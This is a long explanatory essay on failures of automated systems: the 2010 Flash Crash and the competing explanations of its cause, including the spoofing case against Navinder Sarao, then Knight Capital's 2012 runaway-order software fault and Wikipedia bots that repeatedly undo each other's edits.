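Someone sells 100 shares at $39, which triggers the first stop-loss order. That order uses up the remaining offers to buy 200 shares at $39 and all the offers at $38, which triggers the second order. The second order takes all the offers at $37, which triggers the third, and then sells the rest of its shares at $36. The third order takes the last 100 offers at $36 and all 300 at $35. It still has 100 shares to sell, and the only offer left is for one cent a share.

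Investors sold 1,600 shares into buy offers for 1,500. If buyers had offered to take 1,000 shares at each price, the first two sales would have gone through at $39 and the price would never have reached the other investors' stop-loss levels. Selling 100 shares would have changed the price by a dollar instead of making it collapse. Whether a chain like this starts depends on how many buy offers are waiting, so the market makers' departure mattered a great deal.

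Dealers posted stub quotes to satisfy a rule meant to keep markets liquid, and nobody expected them to result in trades. But a program handling a market order takes the best offer available, and for a few minutes the best offer for some shares was a stub quote.

The same thing happened to buyers. If everyone else had stopped selling a share, an investor with a market order to buy it could end up paying a stub selling price. One trade in the auction house Sotheby's went through at $100,000 a share.

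Many of the sales at prices as low as a penny were short sales, in which the seller doesn't own the shares and usually borrows them. In their preliminary findings, CFTC and SEC staff reported that short sales made up about 70% of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:50 p.m. and about 90% in the next five minutes. This seems to conflict with their later finding that many of the most extreme trades began as ordinary customers' orders. Both could be true if dealers sold short on the exchanges to fill those orders, but the preliminary findings don't establish whether they did.

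Exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares, made up about 70% of the US-listed securities whose prices fell by 60% or more. A market maker in such a fund usually protects itself by trading the shares the fund holds, but it can't easily do that when the prices of those shares are changing sharply or when it doubts that the prices are real. The staff listed this difficulty as one possible reason for the falls, along with investors' use of funds to get out of the whole market quickly, stop-loss orders and the trouble with NYSE Arca. Funds that held bonds mostly avoided the worst falls, which suggests that the shares inside the other funds were part of the problem.

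### How far prices fell

The most extreme prices affected a small part of the market. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors traded about 2 billion shares for more than $56 billion, and the CFTC and SEC staff found that over 98% of those shares traded within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price. In their preliminary findings, about 86% of securities had stayed within 10% of that price even at their lowest point of the day, while roughly 1,100 of the nearly 8,000 securities traded had fallen further.

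More than 20,000 trades were at least 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. price, all in only a few hundred of these securities. By about 3 p.m. most prices had returned to normal, as firms checked their data and started buying again. The main indices were already down more than 4% before they suddenly fell another 5% to 6%, and they closed about 3% below the previous day's level.

That evening the exchanges and FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, decided to cancel only trades made at prices more than 60% away from the earlier price. An investor whose stop-loss order had sold a $40 share for a penny got the share back, but one whose order had sold at $20 did not, even though the price was back near $40 within minutes.

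## The dispute over what caused the Flash Crash

Within days of the crash, commentators had blamed a mistyped order for Procter & Gamble shares, delays in the exchanges' price feeds, movements in the yen and a hedge fund's purchase of options. The mistyped-order explanation was soon discarded because the E-mini had already fallen by the time Procter & Gamble's shares plunged. In September 2010 the CFTC and SEC staff traced the crash to the investor's automated sale of 75,000 contracts. Critics objected that the sale was too small a share of the market to have caused the crash. In 2015 the US government accused a trader in west London of manipulating the E-mini on the day of the crash, which raised the possibility that deception had played a part.

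### How much one sale mattered

CME Group, which runs the exchange where the investor sold, replied the day after the regulators published their findings that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the E-minis traded that day and less than 9% of those traded while the program ran. In the three and a half minutes before the low point, when the price fell fastest, the investor made less than 5% of the sales. It sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. CME Group added that other traders could not see how much the investor intended to sell, and that the order was a legitimate hedge for a $75 billion portfolio.

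CME Group had a reason to defend its market, but its figures fit the regulators' account. The program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, that target is only 4.5% of the current volume, so the program's share falls as trading speeds up.

Measuring the sale as a share of volume also understates its size, because so much of that afternoon's volume came from traders reselling the same contracts to each other. The 2014 version of the study by Kirilenko and colleagues allows a better comparison. The program's 35,000 contracts were about 42% of the net sales of investors who were reducing their holdings as prices fell, and slightly more than the gap between those sales and other investors' buying.

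On those numbers, the other sellers would have found enough buyers if the program had never run. But this can't be tested, because many of the buyers probably came after the price dropped, and some of the other sellers were probably selling because of the drop too. The size of the sale alone can't explain the crash, since the same investor had sold as many contracts in one day within the previous year, over more than five hours, without a similar collapse.

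Nanex, a company that sells market data, made the more basic objection that the investor never submitted a marketable order, meaning one that accepts a price somebody is already offering. If so, every contract went to a buyer who chose to pay the program's asking price, and the program could not have used up the standing offers to buy. Kirilenko and colleagues respond by citing the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who found that half of the sell orders were market orders and half were limit orders, which set a minimum price. The investor had given Menkveld its trading data, according to the brokerage firm Themis Trading. Even orders that wait for a buyer push the price down when there are enough of them, because each buyer they attract is one fewer for everyone else's contracts.

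### Fast traders who behaved as usual

Many people blamed high-frequency traders. In a survey that June, over 80% of US retail financial advisers said reliance on computers and high-frequency trading had contributed most to the day's volatility. Kirilenko and colleagues tested this explanation using account records.

The researchers began by finding accounts that acted as go-betweens in the three days before the crash. These accounts traded at least ten contracts on one of those days, ended each day holding very little compared with what they had traded, and stayed close to that position during the day. The researchers called the 16 busiest accounts high-frequency traders and the rest, 179 accounts on the day of the crash, market makers. They drew the line there because the 16th account traded far more often than the 17th. They sorted the accounts by their behaviour before 6 May, so if a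 trader panicked during the crash, the account stayed in its group and the panic would show up in the results.

They then compared the change in each group's holdings in every second with the price change in that second and in the 20 seconds before. In the 2014 version, high-frequency traders normally bought about 31 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick, the smallest possible step, and sold about 31 more when it fell by one. During the crash, the figure was about 33, a difference well within the margin of error. Market makers normally bought about 15 contracts when the price fell by a tick. While the price was collapsing, they bought only about one, and a second later they sold about 11. They tended to buy again some seconds after that, so their usual response seems to have come late. Neither group had the capacity to absorb much of the 75,000-contract sale.

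In 2014, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". By their account, these traders didn't start the fall (an earlier version of the study used the word "trigger" for this), since they behaved on 6 May much as they had on the days before. But their normal behaviour sped up a fall that other people's selling had begun, much as a driver who always follows too closely makes the accident worse when the car in front stops suddenly.

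In the study's example of how this could happen, heavy selling has left offers to buy only 100 contracts at 1,000.00 index points, with the next offers at 999.75. High-frequency traders see that the price is about to drop, sell 100 contracts to those last buyers, and immediately offer to buy 100 at 999.75. If the selling continues, they buy the contracts back a quarter of a point lower and make $1,250 between them. The price would probably have fallen anyway, but their trades make it fall a few milliseconds sooner. The last buyers at 1,000.00 are often slower market makers, who now hold contracts that have lost value. If this keeps happening, these market makers have good reason to buy less or demand a bigger discount, which leaves fewer buyers for the next large sale.

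The trading records fit this pattern. On the three ordinary days, high-frequency traders accounted for about 34% of all the buying that accepted a waiting offer. Their share was 58% for the last 100 contracts before the price rose and 15% for the first 100 contracts at the new price. Selling before a price drop was nearly the same. On 6 May, their share of the last 100 contracts sold before a drop fell from 55% to 39%, while the share of opportunistic traders, a mixed group of accounts, rose from 21% to 34%. So if racing to the last offers made the crash worse, high-frequency traders were far from the only ones doing it.

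No one knows how much worse the racing made the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues wanted to estimate what it cost the slower market makers, but the CFTC had closed academic access to the data after their first results came out. They also warned that other researchers would probably never be able to check their work, because the records are confidential. The version published in 2017 is more cautious. It reports that the fast traders' pattern did not change, but draws no conclusion about cause, because prices and holdings affect each other. It also covers only completed trades, not orders that traders placed and then cancelled.

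### When linked markets came apart

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in an article also titled *The Flash Crash*, proposed that the price fell so far because arbitrage between markets broke down. Suppose that buyers of E-minis would take 1,000 contracts near the current price, and that buyers of shares and index funds would take the equivalent of another 9,000. With arbitragers active, an E-mini seller can in effect reach all 10,000. If they stop, the seller can reach only the first 1,000, and the price has to fall much further to attract more buyers, which can be very expensive for a large seller.

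Menkveld and Yueshen reported in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, that share prices stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and that the first stocks to show the mismatch were also the first to crash. This order of events supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, and they call their evidence "suggestive". If buyers were already leaving some stocks, that alone could have caused the mismatch and, a little later, the crash.

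Their account seems to conflict with the regulators', in which arbitragers kept trading and so spread the selling from futures to shares. Kirilenko and colleagues' figures support the regulators for at least part of the fall. Opportunistic traders, the group that includes arbitragers, bought 31,446 more contracts than they sold during those 13 minutes, which is more than nine-tenths of investors' net selling. Both accounts could be right if arbitragers kept trading for most of the fall and stopped near the bottom, but the 13-minute total can't show whether they did.

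Lee, Cheng and Koh, in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the “Flash Crash” on May 6, 2010?*, reached a related conclusion using an artificial market. Their simulated traders included a market maker, trend followers, who sell when prices fall, and small investors who placed random orders. In earlier work they had found that once trend followers made up more than about 60% to 80% of the traders, nearly all orders were on one side of the market during large price movements, and the market broke down. They found no direct link between the Flash Crash and high-frequency trading. They blamed the number of strategies that responded to the same signals in similar ways, and safety mechanisms that halted some markets while others kept trading. A simulation can show that a mechanism could cause a crash, but the real crash may have had another cause.

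### A warning hidden in the order flow

The economists David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara thought the trouble had been building for hours, whereas the explanations so far begin with a seller or with the minutes around the sale. A market maker loses money when it trades with people who know better than it does where the price is heading. The economists called such trading toxic and reasoned that market makers will eventually leave the market when there is a lot of it.

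They proposed a way to estimate toxicity, known as VPIN, that needs only prices and volumes. The method divides trading into buckets with the same number of contracts in each, and calculates for each bucket

|contracts bought − contracts sold| / contracts in the bucket,

where a contract counts as bought if the buyer started the trade and as sold if the seller did. VPIN is the average over recent buckets. If buyers started 35,000 of the trades in a bucket of 50,000 contracts and sellers started 15,000, the bucket scores 0.4. A completely one-sided bucket scores 1. Easley and his co-authors found abnormally high readings in the hours before the crash.

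If they were right, an exchange might have seen the danger before the large sale began. But in 2014 two other economists, Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko, recalculated the measure and found that it peaked after the crash. They also found that it predicted volatility poorly, and that most of its predictive power came from the amount of trading.

The amount of trading matters because the basic data don't show who started each trade. One simple method counts a whole minute's trading as buying if the price rose and as selling if it fell. On an ordinary day in May 2010, a bucket of 48,000 E-minis would have taken about eight minutes to fill, so rising and falling minutes would partly cancel out. When trading was eight times as fast, one minute would fill the bucket, which would then score 1 regardless of who started the trades. A high reading might therefore mean only that the market was busy.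 Easley and his co-authors defended their measure. Even if the measure works, it could explain why market makers were ready to leave, but not which order drove them out.

### The trader in Hounslow

Navinder Singh Sarao traded E-minis from Hounslow, the west London suburb where his family lived. British police arrested him in April 2015 at the request of the US Justice Department. Fortune (2016) recalled that many people were amazed that one man working from a house could have brought down the world's biggest stock market. The criminal complaint, published in full by the legal blog BrokeAndBroker (2015), had 22 counts: ten of commodities fraud, ten of manipulation, one of wire fraud and one of spoofing, which means placing orders that you intend to cancel before anyone can accept them.

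Sarao used a form of spoofing called layering. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2015) indictment, a trader who does this creates a false impression of supply or demand, then places real trades to exploit the price movement that follows. Someone who sees many sell orders may expect the price to fall, and so sell or lower their own bids. The spoofer can then buy at the lower price, cancel the fake orders and sell when the price recovers.

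According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao's program typically placed four to six very large sell orders, one price step apart, starting at least three or four steps above the lowest price any seller was offering. If that price was 1,150.00, for example, his orders might be at 1,150.75, 1,151.00, 1,151.25 and 1,151.50. When the market moved, the program moved all the orders with it, so they stayed visible but were very unlikely to trade.

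On 6 May Sarao's program ran for more than four hours and 25 minutes in total. It changed its orders over 81,000 times, and other traders bought only 81 contracts from them. Before he cancelled the orders, they totalled 3,100 to 3,600 contracts, worth about $170 million to $200 million, and made up 20% to 29% of all the sell orders in the order book. He also placed other fake orders.

The main difficulty in blaming him is that he cancelled the program's orders, his largest, at 2:40 p.m. New York time. That was eight minutes after the large sale started and about a minute before the price began its steepest fall, and cancelling sell orders should, if anything, raise the price. The orders could still have contributed if hours of apparent selling pressure had persuaded some buyers to leave or lower their bids, because the market would then have been weaker when the real selling sped up.

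In its settlement with Sarao, the CFTC makes a similar but indirect argument. Sarao admitted that his orders contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders. According to the CFTC, this imbalance contributed to a sudden loss of liquidity, which, together with other events, contributed to the crash. The settlement leaves open how much of the imbalance was his, and because he settled, the CFTC never had to prove the connection at trial. The settlement also says he successfully manipulated the E-mini on at least 12 days between 2010 and 2014. The Flash Crash happened on only one of those days, so his methods alone were not enough to cause such a crash.

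Some economists who studied the entire order book, millisecond by millisecond, thought it highly unlikely that Navinder Sarao's orders had caused the crash. Unlike Kirilenko and colleagues, they had data on orders that never traded. They also stressed that any claim about the crash's cause needs large caveats.

After his extradition in November 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. The plea covered a scheme running from at least January 2009 to at least April 2014. He admitted making at least $12.8 million from it, NDTV reported. In the CFTC's case, he agreed to give up about $12.9 million in gains, pay a $25.7 million penalty and never again trade in the markets the agency regulates.

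He had faced a maximum of 380 years in prison. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home detention, on top of the four months he had already spent in a London jail. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020), prosecutors had asked her to spare him more time in jail because he had given "extraordinary cooperation" in identifying other market cheats. The light sentence is therefore weak evidence about how much he contributed to the crash.

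### What the accounts agree on

In all of these accounts, the crash depended on a shortage of buyers. CME Group accepted that bad news from Europe had reduced liquidity, Menkveld and Yueshen think the seller could reach only the buyers in one market, and the CFTC's case against Sarao relies on a loss of liquidity. The main accounts also agree that many traders' systems responded to the same prices and orders within seconds, faster than new buyers arrived. They disagree about what started the fall and whether arbitrage spread it or failed to contain it.

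The suspected triggers also occurred separately without a crash. The investor had made a sale of the same size before, and Sarao went on spoofing for years. It is therefore more plausible that several factors combined on an unusually fragile afternoon than that any one of them caused the crash. Because there was only one such afternoon, the share of each factor is almost impossible to measure.

Sarao planned to mislead other traders and push the price down, so not every participant acted in good faith. But his method needed only a small fall that he could buy into, followed by a recovery. Neither the CFTC's account nor the Justice Department's charges suggest that he wanted share prices across the country to collapse. If his orders did contribute, other traders' reactions turned a small deliberate fraud into a much larger fall than he intended.

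Sarao's program is also the hardest of those involved to classify. It moved its orders whenever the market came close to accepting them, which looks a little like an agent getting around an obstacle. But it followed a fixed rule, and it was Sarao who aimed to deceive people. The programs that reacted to his orders could not detect that the orders were fake, and would have reacted the same way to genuine sell orders of the same size.

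## A program that could not tell its orders were filled: Knight Capital, 2012

Economists still argue about what caused the Flash Crash, but the cause of Knight Capital's loss is fairly clear. The fault was in the firm's own software, and the SEC traced it back nine years in its 2013 order against Knight. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them, but press reports from August 2012 agree on the main points.

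Knight was a broker and market maker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares. Many of its orders came from firms that serve small investors, such as TD Ameritrade. The program that failed, SMARS, took customers' orders from other parts of Knight's system and sent them to the exchanges. SMARS normally accounted for 1% or more of US share trading.

### Nine years of small changes

SMARS split a customer's order, the parent, into smaller child orders when too few shares were on offer to fill it at once. If a customer wants 500 shares and SMARS sends child orders for 100 at a time, it has to stop after five are filled, so something has to keep count of the shares already bought.

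An old feature of SMARS called Power Peg had a counter that added up the shares the child orders had bought or sold, and stopped Power Peg once the total matched the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code, for use in another application. After that, the counter no longer stopped Power Peg when an order was complete. Nobody noticed, because Knight didn't retest Power Peg, which it no longer used.

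In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange set up a trading scheme for small investors' orders. It hoped to win back trading it had lost to market makers, according to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012). The SEC approved the scheme on 3 July, and it was due to start on 1 August. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) reports that the exchange issued three other rule changes on the launch day. Knight may have begun preparing before the approval, and the SEC did not blame the timetable.

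Knight wrote new code for the scheme, intending it to replace Power Peg. It reused Power Peg's old flag, a marker on an order that can be set to "yes", to tell SMARS which orders should use the new code. This was safe as long as every server had that code. Knight began installing it on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

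| Year | Change | Why it did no damage on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight left Power Peg on its servers | No orders used it |
| 2005 | Knight moved the counter | Power Peg needed it, but no orders used Power Peg |
| 2012 | Knight reused Power Peg's flag | On an updated server, the flag could start only the new code |
| 2012 | A technician missed the eighth server | Customers had no use for the flag until the scheme opened |

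Any three of these mistakes alone would probably not have caused the losses. If the counter had still worked, for example, the eighth server would have handled its orders with outdated code but stopped at the right number of shares. If Knight had chosen a new flag, Power Peg would not have started.

The finance blog post *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* ranks the untested 2005 change as the worst mistake and the missed server as perhaps the least serious. That seems right, since anyone copying files to eight machines will eventually miss one. *Developer Operations and Engineering Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) reports that software engineers blame Knight's testing and release practices, but suggests that even the best practices probably could not prevent every failure of this kind.

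### The morning of 1 August

The first signs of trouble came before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., customer orders for early trading caused a Knight system to send staff e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them by 9:30 a.m. The messages named the feature that was about to fail, but nobody acted on them before or after the market opened.

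The SEC found that Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and that staff generally did not read messages of this type when they arrived. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the e-mails as alerts and recommends more discipline in dealing with alerts, but the staff had not ignored an alarm, because Knight had never made this error trigger one.

At 9:30 a.m. the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg. After filling a customer's order for 500 shares, the server kept sending child orders for it in rapid succession. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not send this information to SMARS.

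Power Peg processed 212 customer orders that morning and traded 397 million shares, an average of nearly 1.9 million per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It had not borrowed the shares it sold short or arranged to borrow them, which broke another SEC rule.

| | Total | Average over 45 minutes |
|---|---|---|
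| Trades | over 4 million | about 1,500 a second |
| Shares traded | 397 million | about 147,000 a second |
| Unwanted positions, bought and sold short | $6.65 billion | about $148 million a minute |
| Loss | over $460 million | about $10 million a minute |

These are averages, and the pace of trading varied widely. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and De La Merced, describes a New York Times analysis that compared trading on the New York Stock Exchange with the average for the previous seven days. Volume was 12% higher in the first minute and 116% higher by the third. At 9:58 a.m. it was six times the average, and it then fell sharply.

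Knight's response made the problem worse. Its technicians uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it, a natural thing to try because the trouble had started on the code's first day. But incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg became active on those servers too, and up to eight servers could now make the error instead of one. The SEC's order doesn't give the time of the removal. The removal might explain why volume kept rising for nearly half an hour, but customers' orders arriving throughout the morning could have had the same effect.

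### Why it took so long to stop

People noticed very early that something was wrong. Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that exchange officials phoned Knight at about 9:35 a.m. to ask about unusual price swings. Senior Knight staff had also seen large positions building up when the market opened.

Staff saw the trades in Knight's 33 Account, which temporarily held trades that the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account held trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where these had come from. Gulf News' *Knight Group trading loss linked to old software* reports that they looked through eight sets of software before finding the cause.

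Their main monitoring tool, PMON, was little help. It relied on a person to notice problems and didn't show each account's limits, so that person had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its figures inaccurate during an emergency.

Knight's staff could have stopped the trading before looking for the cause. Traders at other firms told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues they were astonished, because they would expect a trading firm to have a kill switch, which cuts a malfunctioning program off from the market. IEEE Spectrum's *"Knuckleheads" in IT Responsible for Errant Trading, Knight Capital CEO Claims* concludes that Knight had no effective kill switch. The SEC found that Knight's technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

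Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012) notes that most high-frequency traders can stop whenever they sense trouble, but a market maker like Knight must keep trading unless there is a major error. That obligation could explain a few minutes of hesitation, but not 45, since millions of unwanted trades are obviously a major error.

It isn't clear who ended the trading. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the exchange called several times before deciding to shut Knight off, while the SEC's order says only that Knight stopped sending orders.

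### Limits that did not apply

One of Knight's limits kept a child order's price within 9.5% of the best price available when SMARS received the parent order. But it did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened and were intended for the opening auction, as the 212 were. It would also have let through any number of unwanted trades at ordinary prices.

Another limit, of $2 million, applied to the 33 Account, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. At that morning's average pace, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in under a second. Even at a hundredth of that pace, they would have passed it in less than a minute and a half.

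A firm of Knight's size might have needed a much higher limit across all its trading. At the average pace, an automatic cutoff at $100 million would have stopped trading after about 40 seconds. Knight eventually lost about 7 cents for each dollar of its unwanted positions. At that rate it would have lost about $7 million, and probably less, because smaller trades move prices less.

Another of Knight's trading groups already had certain strategies that shut down automatically when their profits or losses went beyond set limits. The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system to stop quoting after a trade and added a check of test data to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other programs could make expensive mistakes too.

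Knight needed to compare the orders SMARS sent out with the customers' orders it received. It checked customers' orders before they reached SMARS, but no check at that stage could have caught the error, because those orders were correct. A rule to stop once SMARS had traded twice as many shares as the customer wanted would have been enough. The blog post that ranked Knight's mistakes objects to some of the SEC's reasoning, and compares a demand for further checks inside SMARS to asking every part of a website to check a customer's password again. But SMARS turned each order into many new ones, while a password stays the same as it passes through a website.

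The post also points out, fairly, that Knight made its two worst mistakes, in 2003 and 2005, before the SEC adopted the rule it later enforced, which requires brokers to control the risks of automated trading. But the SEC based its case on the controls that Knight lacked between July 2011 and August 2012, when the rule was in force and Power Peg was still on the servers.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) found similar gaps in the published code of seven trading systems built on large language models. None had code outside the model that limited losses or position size. One lacked the stop-loss described in its paper, and two contained safeguards that never ran. None of the seven could send an order to an exchange as published, so these gaps do no damage until someone connects a system to a brokerage account.

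### Who paid

The SEC found that in 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight's trading made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to a price change of more than 5%. In 37 of those, it made up more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones.

Knight said its clients were not harmed, according to The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012). That claim is compatible with the SEC's findings, because the people who got worse prices could have been customers of other firms.

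Knight lost money largely because its own trades moved prices against it. If its buying pushed a $10 share up to $10.70, it paid more and more for shares that would be worth about $10 again once the buying stopped. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) attributed the loss to Knight having to sell overvalued shares back at lower prices. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that Goldman Sachs agreed to take the unwanted shares at a discount. Much of the money Knight lost therefore went to other traders.

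The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012). It cancelled trades priced at least 30% above or below the day's opening price. Shares in Wizzard Software, for example, had closed at $3.50 the night before and rose above $14. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange* (2012) gives the cutoff for Wizzard as $4.68, so a purchase at $4.60 stood, though it was far above the previous close.

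Knight asked the SEC for an exemption that would have reduced its burden, but the agency refused. The SEC had become stricter about cancelling mistaken trades since the Flash Crash (Lincoln Daily News, 2012). Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said he respected the decision but thought the trades were an error "by any definition". The strict approach was hard on Knight, but it protected the traders on the other side. In 2010, fear that exchanges would cancel trades had helped to drive buyers away.

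The loss was larger than Knight's revenue of $289 million for the previous quarter. Its shares fell 32% on the day of the error and another 63% the next day. Knight Capital Group (2012) told investors that customers and trading partners had lost confidence in it, and that the resulting cash shortage would have threatened its survival without outside help.

On 6 August a group of financial firms gave Knight $400 million for the right to about 267 million new shares, or about $1.50 each, compared with a share price of $10.33 before the error. The new shares would amount to 73% of the company (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*). Knight put its final trading loss at $461.1 million and took a further $143 million charge for damage to its brand and competitive position.

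One of the rescuers, the trading firm Getco, merged with Knight in July 2013 in a deal worth $1.4 billion, according to City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake*. Joyce resigned two days after the merger closed, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Knight brokerage exec leaves a year after trading meltdown* (2013). That October, the SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what the error had cost.

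### A fault inside one firm

Knight's program kept sending orders because customers' orders had arrived and it received no signal that they were complete. Unlike the Amazon sellers' programs, it didn't need another program to keep it going, and its own trades didn't cause it to trade more.

Knight's loss came from a missing feedback loop, and it was so large because the program was very fast and had no limit. The counter had returned the result of each trade to Power Peg, bringing the program closer to stopping. Without the counter, unwanted trades piled up until someone intervened, faster as more customers' orders arrived and the fault spread to more servers. Damage that grows this way is easier to contain than damage that multiplies itself, because stopping it in half the time prevents roughly half of it.

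The Japan Times' *When speed kills* (2012) reports that other firms' programs detected the errors and traded against Knight. This probably made the loss larger and helps to explain who received the money, but nothing suggests that it made Knight's program send more orders.

Knight is therefore a poor example of systemic risk as *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) defines it. That definition covers harmful events that emerge from the interaction of more than one active agent. Knight better fits the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex, tightly coupled systems are prone to accidents in which small failures combine. Min and Borch (2022) apply this theory to automated markets in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading*, drawing on 189 interviews and fieldwork at a trading firm. Knight's accident combined an old feature, a moved counter, a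 reused flag and a missed server, all under one company's control.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) also treats Knight as one firm's failure. It multiplies the chance of a fault by the degree of automation and the possible loss, and from Knight's loss it works backwards to a 98% chance that a software update would fail. That figure can't be right, since a firm whose updates nearly always failed could not have handled a tenth of US share trading. The calculation treats the loss from one accident as the average loss per update. One accident can show how bad a failure might be, but it is very little evidence of how often failures happen.

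The damage also stayed mostly within the stocks that Knight traded. NPR reported that the Dow was up about 0.25% at 12:45 p.m. that day. One likely reason is that Knight bought about as much as it sold across the market, with a difference of only $350 million, while the investor in the Flash Crash sold $4.1 billion of contracts on a single index. If most of the 212 customers had been selling, the same fault could have sold more than $6 billion of stock in 45 minutes, and other firms' programs might have reacted very differently.

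## Programs that undo each other's edits: Wikipedia's bots

Knight's error stayed within one firm, but on Wikipedia, people who have never met run bots on the same pages, each bot following rules its owner wrote. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that bots usually make up less than 0.1% of an edition's users but made about 15% of all edits in 2014. In small and endangered languages, they often make more than half.

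Most of the work bots do on Wikipedia is routine. A typical bot goes through a long list of pages, looks for a pattern in the text and replaces it with something else. It takes no account of who wrote the old text or why. If another bot inserts the pattern that this one removes, the two can keep undoing each other's edits until a person steps in.

### Two rules that clash

Geiger and Halfaker (2017) traced one such case in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. Mathbot maintained 54 alphabetical lists of mathematicians and mathematical topics, and FrescoBot corrected untidy links.

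The short form of a Wikipedia link is the title of the target page in double square brackets. The long form adds a vertical bar and the words that readers will see, so a link to the page on the philosopher Xenocrates can appear as "see the Xenocrates article". Mathbot always used the long form, even when the displayed words were the same as the title. FrescoBot shortened any long link whose displayed words matched the title.

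Mathbot updated its lists every day, and FrescoBot ran every month or two. Each time FrescoBot shortened the links, Mathbot's next update brought the long ones back. The conflict lasted from April 2010 to October 2012 and produced 41 reverts. That is about 20 rounds, or one every six weeks, because each round had to wait for FrescoBot to run again. The conflict ended when someone raised it on a discussion page and a developer fixed it.

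Readers saw the same words throughout. This loop had a gain of exactly 1 because every round left the page as it had been before. Nothing on Mathbot's lists grew the way the fly book's price had, which is probably why nobody noticed for two and a half years.

### Counting the reverts

Tsvetkova and colleagues studied how common such disputes were, using data from Wikipedia's launch in January 2001 to a date between February 2010 and October 2011, depending on the language. For every version of every article, they calculated a hash, a short code that is the same whenever the text is the same. If a new version's hash matched an older one's, somebody had restored the older text. They counted the person or bot who restored it as the reverter, and whoever had made the first edit after the restored version as the reverted editor. The method works in any language because it doesn't require understanding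 the text.

To find the bots, the researchers searched for account names containing some variation of "bot" and added accounts with official bot status. Of the 6,627 candidates, they confirmed 1,549 as bots and matched each to its owner.

Bots on the English edition averaged 105 reverts, compared with three for humans. Bots averaged 185 on the Portuguese edition and 24 on the German. These figures mostly reflect how much each group edits. Adjusting for the number of edits removed the gap between Portuguese and German bots, and reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans'.

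Bots typically took about a month to revert each other, while the gaps between humans' reverts clustered around two minutes, 24 hours and a year. Many human editors use tools that alert them to changes on chosen pages, but bots work through pages in turn. Wikipedia's rules also usually require a bot to wait ten seconds between edits, limiting it to about 260,000 edits a month, so a bot with a long list of pages may take weeks to return to one.

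Tsvetkova and colleagues also kept a running score for each pair of editors, adding one when the first reverted the second and subtracting one when the second reverted the first. In human pairs, one editor usually did nearly all the reverting, while bot pairs were more balanced. The proportion of bot pairs that reverted each other did not fall over the decade, which the researchers took as a sign that bot owners had not become quicker at spotting conflicts.

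Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions, such as Xqbot and SieBot. The same articles, including those on Uzbekistan, Niels Bohr and Arnold Schwarzenegger, attracted many bot reverts in several languages. The researchers suggested that editions had slightly different naming rules and that owners ran their bots "without a formal mechanism for coordination with other bot owners". They concluded that bots designed to help could end up in "continuous disagreement", and that this mattered for the design of other artificial agents, including self-driving cars.

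### Reading the reverts

Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker had each volunteered on Wikipedia for over ten years, and this account did not match what they had seen. Both had also worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, and Halfaker still did. So they knew the bots well but also had some interest in showing that Wikipedia managed them properly.

A new dataset covers seven language editions of Wikipedia up to the end of 2016 and contains 561,936 reverts between bots in articles. Half of these reverts undid an edit more than 62 days old, and on the English edition the median age was 138 days. In 93.9% of cases, the bot whose edit was undone never reverted the other bot on that page.

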